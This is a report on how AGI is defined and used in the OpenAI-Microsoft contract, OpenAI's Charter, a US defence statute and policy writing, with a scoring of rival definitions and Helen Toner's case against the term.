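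| Exclusivity | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first | No mention |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap, whatever the progress of the technology |
| Who decides whether AGI has arrived | OpenAI declares it and the panel verifies it | No mention |

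The October terms had already made a declaration of AGI less important, since Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models even after one. But a declaration would still have helped OpenAI by ending the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive rights, and by cutting off Microsoft's access to research methods. The terms also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with others, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, it had to keep its models below a certain amount of computing.

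Neither company said in these announcements who would sit on the panel or what test it would apply. In February 2026 they said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but did not say what it was. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the panel would have looked at economically valuable work, profits or both.

Willison concludes that the April terms ended the clause, and he is probably right, because fixed dates now govern the payments and the main licence. The announcement leaves open what happened to the panel and the research rights, but according to the newsletter techtrenches.dev, Brockman told reporters in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". If that is accurate, the "AGI era" he welcomed at the same briefing had no effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

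A date is much harder to dispute than the arrival of AGI, so OpenAI and Microsoft can plan better. But the original clause also kept AGI out of a commercial licence, on the theory that something so powerful shouldn't belong to OpenAI's investors. The current terms don't exclude it, so if OpenAI built AGI by anyone's definition in 2028, Microsoft would have a licence to it for about four more years.

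### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI made another commitment that depends on AGI in its 2018 Charter. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without enough time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

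This trigger is a forecast, so it could apply well before AGI exists, and people who disagree about the forecast will disagree about whether it applies. In July 2026, the median date for Metaculus's easier AGI question was August 2028, which implies that from August 2026 somebody had about an even chance of success within two years. The same point comes in October 2030 for the harder question and in about 2055 for the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. These forecasts cover the whole world, so any single project would presumably reach even odds later.

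The trigger is also least likely to apply in a close race, which is the kind of race the promise was supposed to prevent. Suppose OpenAI and two rivals are competing, one of the three is certain to build AGI within two years, and each has a one-in-three chance of being first. Neither rival's chance is high enough to activate the trigger, so OpenAI could keep competing without breaking its promise.

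The Charter doesn't appoint anyone to judge a rival's chances or its values. In practice OpenAI would be the judge, and it would lose its independence as a competitor if it decided in the rival's favor. It could always find the rival insufficiently safety-conscious. And if AGI has already arrived at OpenAI, as Brockman believes, no rival can build it first and the promise no longer applies.

Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside, because the principles it published that month don't repeat the promise to do so. Altman had recently written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. That differs from helping whichever careful project is ahead, as the Charter promises. However, leaving a promise out of a new document doesn't cancel it, and the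 Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the promise included.

### AGI in an American statute

Section 1535 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, uses the term "artificial general intelligence" several times without defining it. The text is in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The section sets up a committee of senior defence officials to prepare for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee must assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and it must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The section does define "innovation ecosystem" and, by reference to an older law, "artificial intelligence".

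An earlier bill did include a test. Senator Mike Rounds introduced it in July 2025 to propose a very similar committee, with AGI in its name. The bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025), defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems designed for specific tasks.

Like many others, that definition doesn't specify the reference group or the tasks. The word "potential" also causes difficulty, because a system that can't yet match people may have the potential to do so after more training or with a better harness. Depending on how strictly one reads the definition, either the language models of 2025 already qualified or no system did.

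Congress may have done little harm by omitting the definition. A committee that studies the future can consider several kinds of AGI and doesn't need to know the day one arrives. But if a law required a licence to build AGI or banned its use in weapons, a developer would need to know in advance whether its system was covered, and a court would have to define AGI if Congress had not.

### What a workable rule would need

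A rule that attaches consequences to AGI needs a judge whose income doesn't depend on the verdict. The panel of October 2025 was a clear improvement on OpenAI's board in this respect, assuming the companies would have chosen its members fairly. But independence isn't enough, because two honest panels could compare AI with different groups of people and reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

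The contract or law therefore has to specify the reference group, the kind of tasks and the conditions before anyone applies the test. The conditions include a price limit, the length of the trial and the harness, which made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The rule should set the procedure for drawing tasks at random, but not the tasks themselves.

When the stakes are high, gaming an AGI declaration is worth a lot of effort. In an invented version of the October terms, a successful declaration saves OpenAI $8 billion, and the panel has a 5% chance of accepting a weak claim. The attempt is worth $400 million on average, so a failed claim would have to cost the company more than about $420 million to make trying unprofitable. If OpenAI could also try again before a new panel every year, with the same chance each time, it would have a 23% chance of succeeding at least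 once in five years. A rule should therefore limit repeated claims or make them expensive.

Who can start the process also matters. Under the October terms, the panel could verify a declaration only after OpenAI had made one. That was adequate for a clause that would benefit OpenAI, because OpenAI had good reason to make the declaration. It would fail for a safety rule that placed burdens on whoever built AGI, because no developer would ask for the verdict. For such a rule, a regulator or an outside researcher would need to be able to request a test.

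These requirements are so demanding that another trigger will usually be better. Money can depend on dates and caps, as in the April terms, and safety precautions can depend on particular dangerous abilities. Fried reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI designated as "critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that it may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. That designation restricted who could use the model's most powerful cyber abilities, whereas Brockman's remarks about AGI led to no restrictions. The prospect of the designation had already delayed the release for more safety testing.

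Specific triggers still need an independent judge. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions under its safety framework, so the company judges how dangerous its own product is. But experts can at least test whether a model can break into a well-protected computer, even if they disagree about what intelligence is.

### Scoring the definitions

Some definitions would serve a public judge better than others. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, scores them as high, partial or low on five criteria:

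- Testability: whether competent people could carry out the test and agree on the result.
- Generality: whether the definition requires a wide range of abilities that is fixed in advance, or success in conditions the system wasn't prepared for.
- Autonomy: whether it says clearly if a system must set its own goals or may simply respond to requests. Either answer earns a high score.
- Reference standard: whether it specifies the people or the threshold to compare the system with.
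- Stability: whether the rule keeps the same meaning over time, so that nobody can change it after seeing the results.

Each family of definitions has one example, which receives the scores.

| Family and example | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Reference standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at many tasks (a composite of common claims) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
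| Economic (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet and ARC) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position, that people shouldn't try to agree on one definition, gets only one score, a low one for testability. Aguilera Briones deliberately doesn't add the scores up, and reports separately who wrote each definition, who gains from it, who certifies the result and who can change the rule. OpenAI's Charter does badly on these points because the company wrote it, has a financial interest in the verdict and can revise it internally.

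Aguilera Briones then tests the definitions on a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can be confirmed only under the first family of definitions, and only if one accepts the claimant's choice of tasks. Under the economic family, the result is unclear without evidence that AI is replacing labour. Morris and colleagues had rated the models of their time as Emerging, and the claim was not confirmed under either of the last two families. Part of the claim's appeal comes from the phrase "well-educated adult", which Hendrycks and colleagues also use. They require a system to match such a person in all ten abilities, whereas the claim requires only that it outperform one on many tasks.

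The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, before AI systems got near-perfect scores on the ARC tests. Those scores show that the mark for testability in the last row is too high, because competent people can agree on Astra's score without agreeing that it establishes AGI. The tests have no pass mark for AGI, which a judge would need to reach a verdict, so "partial" would be fairer.

High marks also don't make a definition good. Someone could define AGI as a system that, when prompted, scores above the median 18-year-old on a fixed list of fifty named school exams. That definition would deserve high marks on all five criteria and beat every definition in the table. Yet a system that met it might be useless in an office. Aguilera Briones accepts this limit, since the scores measure only how well a definition would settle a public dispute. The scores are also one person's judgments, which no second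 scorer has checked.

For governments, the most useful questions are about who controls a definition. OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their clause twice when it no longer suited them, but a country whose law borrowed the same definition would have had no say. Aguilera Briones is particularly concerned about Latin America, where 19 countries produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of global AI investment. Such countries needn't write every standard themselves, but they should be able to examine a foreign one, certify systems against it locally and refuse later changes.

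### The case against the word

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, thinks people should now stop using the term AGI for most purposes. In a 2026 essay, she describes it as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When all AI was narrow and AGI was far off, the differences between those ideas didn't matter, and the term was clear enough as a name for something much more capable and general.

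The term "AGI" would have stayed useful if AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, because a system would then have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, AI has improved unevenly, meeting some definitions while remaining far from others. In Toner's picture, we are now inside the cloud, and the word no longer points in any direction. One person may use it for OpenAI's o3 with some tools, another for AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third for a conscious machine that works like a brain, and all three may believe they are discussing the same thing.

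She thinks the term "AGI" had stopped being useful by late 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general but not at human level in most ways. People then began to speak of "general-purpose artificial intelligence" as if it were entirely different from AGI.

Her replacements depend on what the speaker wants to say. For someone who simply means that AI still has a long way to go, "AI that's far more capable than what we have today" is enough, or "superintelligence", which she considers vague but still distant enough to be useful. Someone who expects a sudden change in the world should name the milestone that would cause it:

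- Fully automated AI research, which could make AI improve much faster.
- AI as adaptable as people, which could lead to huge and permanent job losses.
- Self-sufficient AI, which wouldn't need people to supply its energy or chips and could therefore do without them.
- AI that is conscious or has moral status for some other reason, which should change how people treat it.

The second milestone is very close to the learning definition, and Toner's reason for it shows why learning matters to workers. A bookkeeper replaced by a frozen system can retrain for work the system can't do. But if an AI can learn any new job as quickly as she can, and more cheaply, retraining won't help her for long. A system that already did nearly every job could cause severe unemployment without learning anything, but people would still have an advantage in any new jobs that appeared.

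These milestones are imprecise too. If AI does all the experiments but people still choose the research priorities, it is debatable whether AI research is fully automated. It is also unclear which people an AI must match to be "as adaptable as people". But the disagreement is narrower, and the speaker has at least said which consequence worries her. Toner also takes up AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's complaint that dry phrases such as "cognitive tasks" bore people. She suggests that those who expect an enormous transformation should describe vivid events, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year.

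The term "superintelligence" may not stay useful for long. One of Toner's readers saw the same cycle of misleading definitions starting with it, and blamed people who benefit from claiming success. If that is the main cause, new terms will become less useful too. The more specific milestones should last longer, because it is harder to falsely claim that AI runs its own power stations and chip factories.

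### Reasons to keep it

Toner concedes that vague words such as "love" and "justice" can be useful. People can discuss justice while disagreeing about it, although a judge needs more specific laws to decide a case. Similarly, METR's overview describes several definitions of AGI, chooses one and uses it for the rest of the document. Stating the chosen definition takes only a sentence and removes most of the confusion Toner describes, though the confusion can return if someone quotes a conclusion without the definition.

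A general term can also cover what a list leaves out. A frozen system that could do nearly any remote job would transform the economy, yet it doesn't clearly match any of Toner's four milestones. It isn't as adaptable as people, it depends on them for energy and chips, and it may be neither conscious nor good enough at research to replace every scientist. Toner could add it to her list, but a list can only include what someone has already thought of. The defence officials on the steering committee have to prepare for systems nobody has seen, so a broad term is useful to them.

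The best reason to keep the word "AGI" is that people need it to hold OpenAI to its promises. OpenAI raised money, recruited staff and won public trust by promising that AGI would benefit everyone, and its obligations are still stated in those terms. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its nonprofit purpose, points out that the agreements behind OpenAI's 2025 restructuring bind the company to this mission. The company must consider only the mission when it makes decisions about safety and security, and the nonprofit that oversees it can appoint and remove its directors. If "AGI" had no clear meaning, it would be harder to show that the company had neglected its mission.

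Although imprecise, the Charter's definition is useful for the same reason. techtrenches.dev reported that OpenAI published no GDPval score for Astra in the launch announcement or the safety document. GDPval is the company's closest thing to a test of its own definition. The missing score doesn't prove that Astra would have done badly, but people can ask for it because OpenAI wrote down in 2018 what it meant by AGI.
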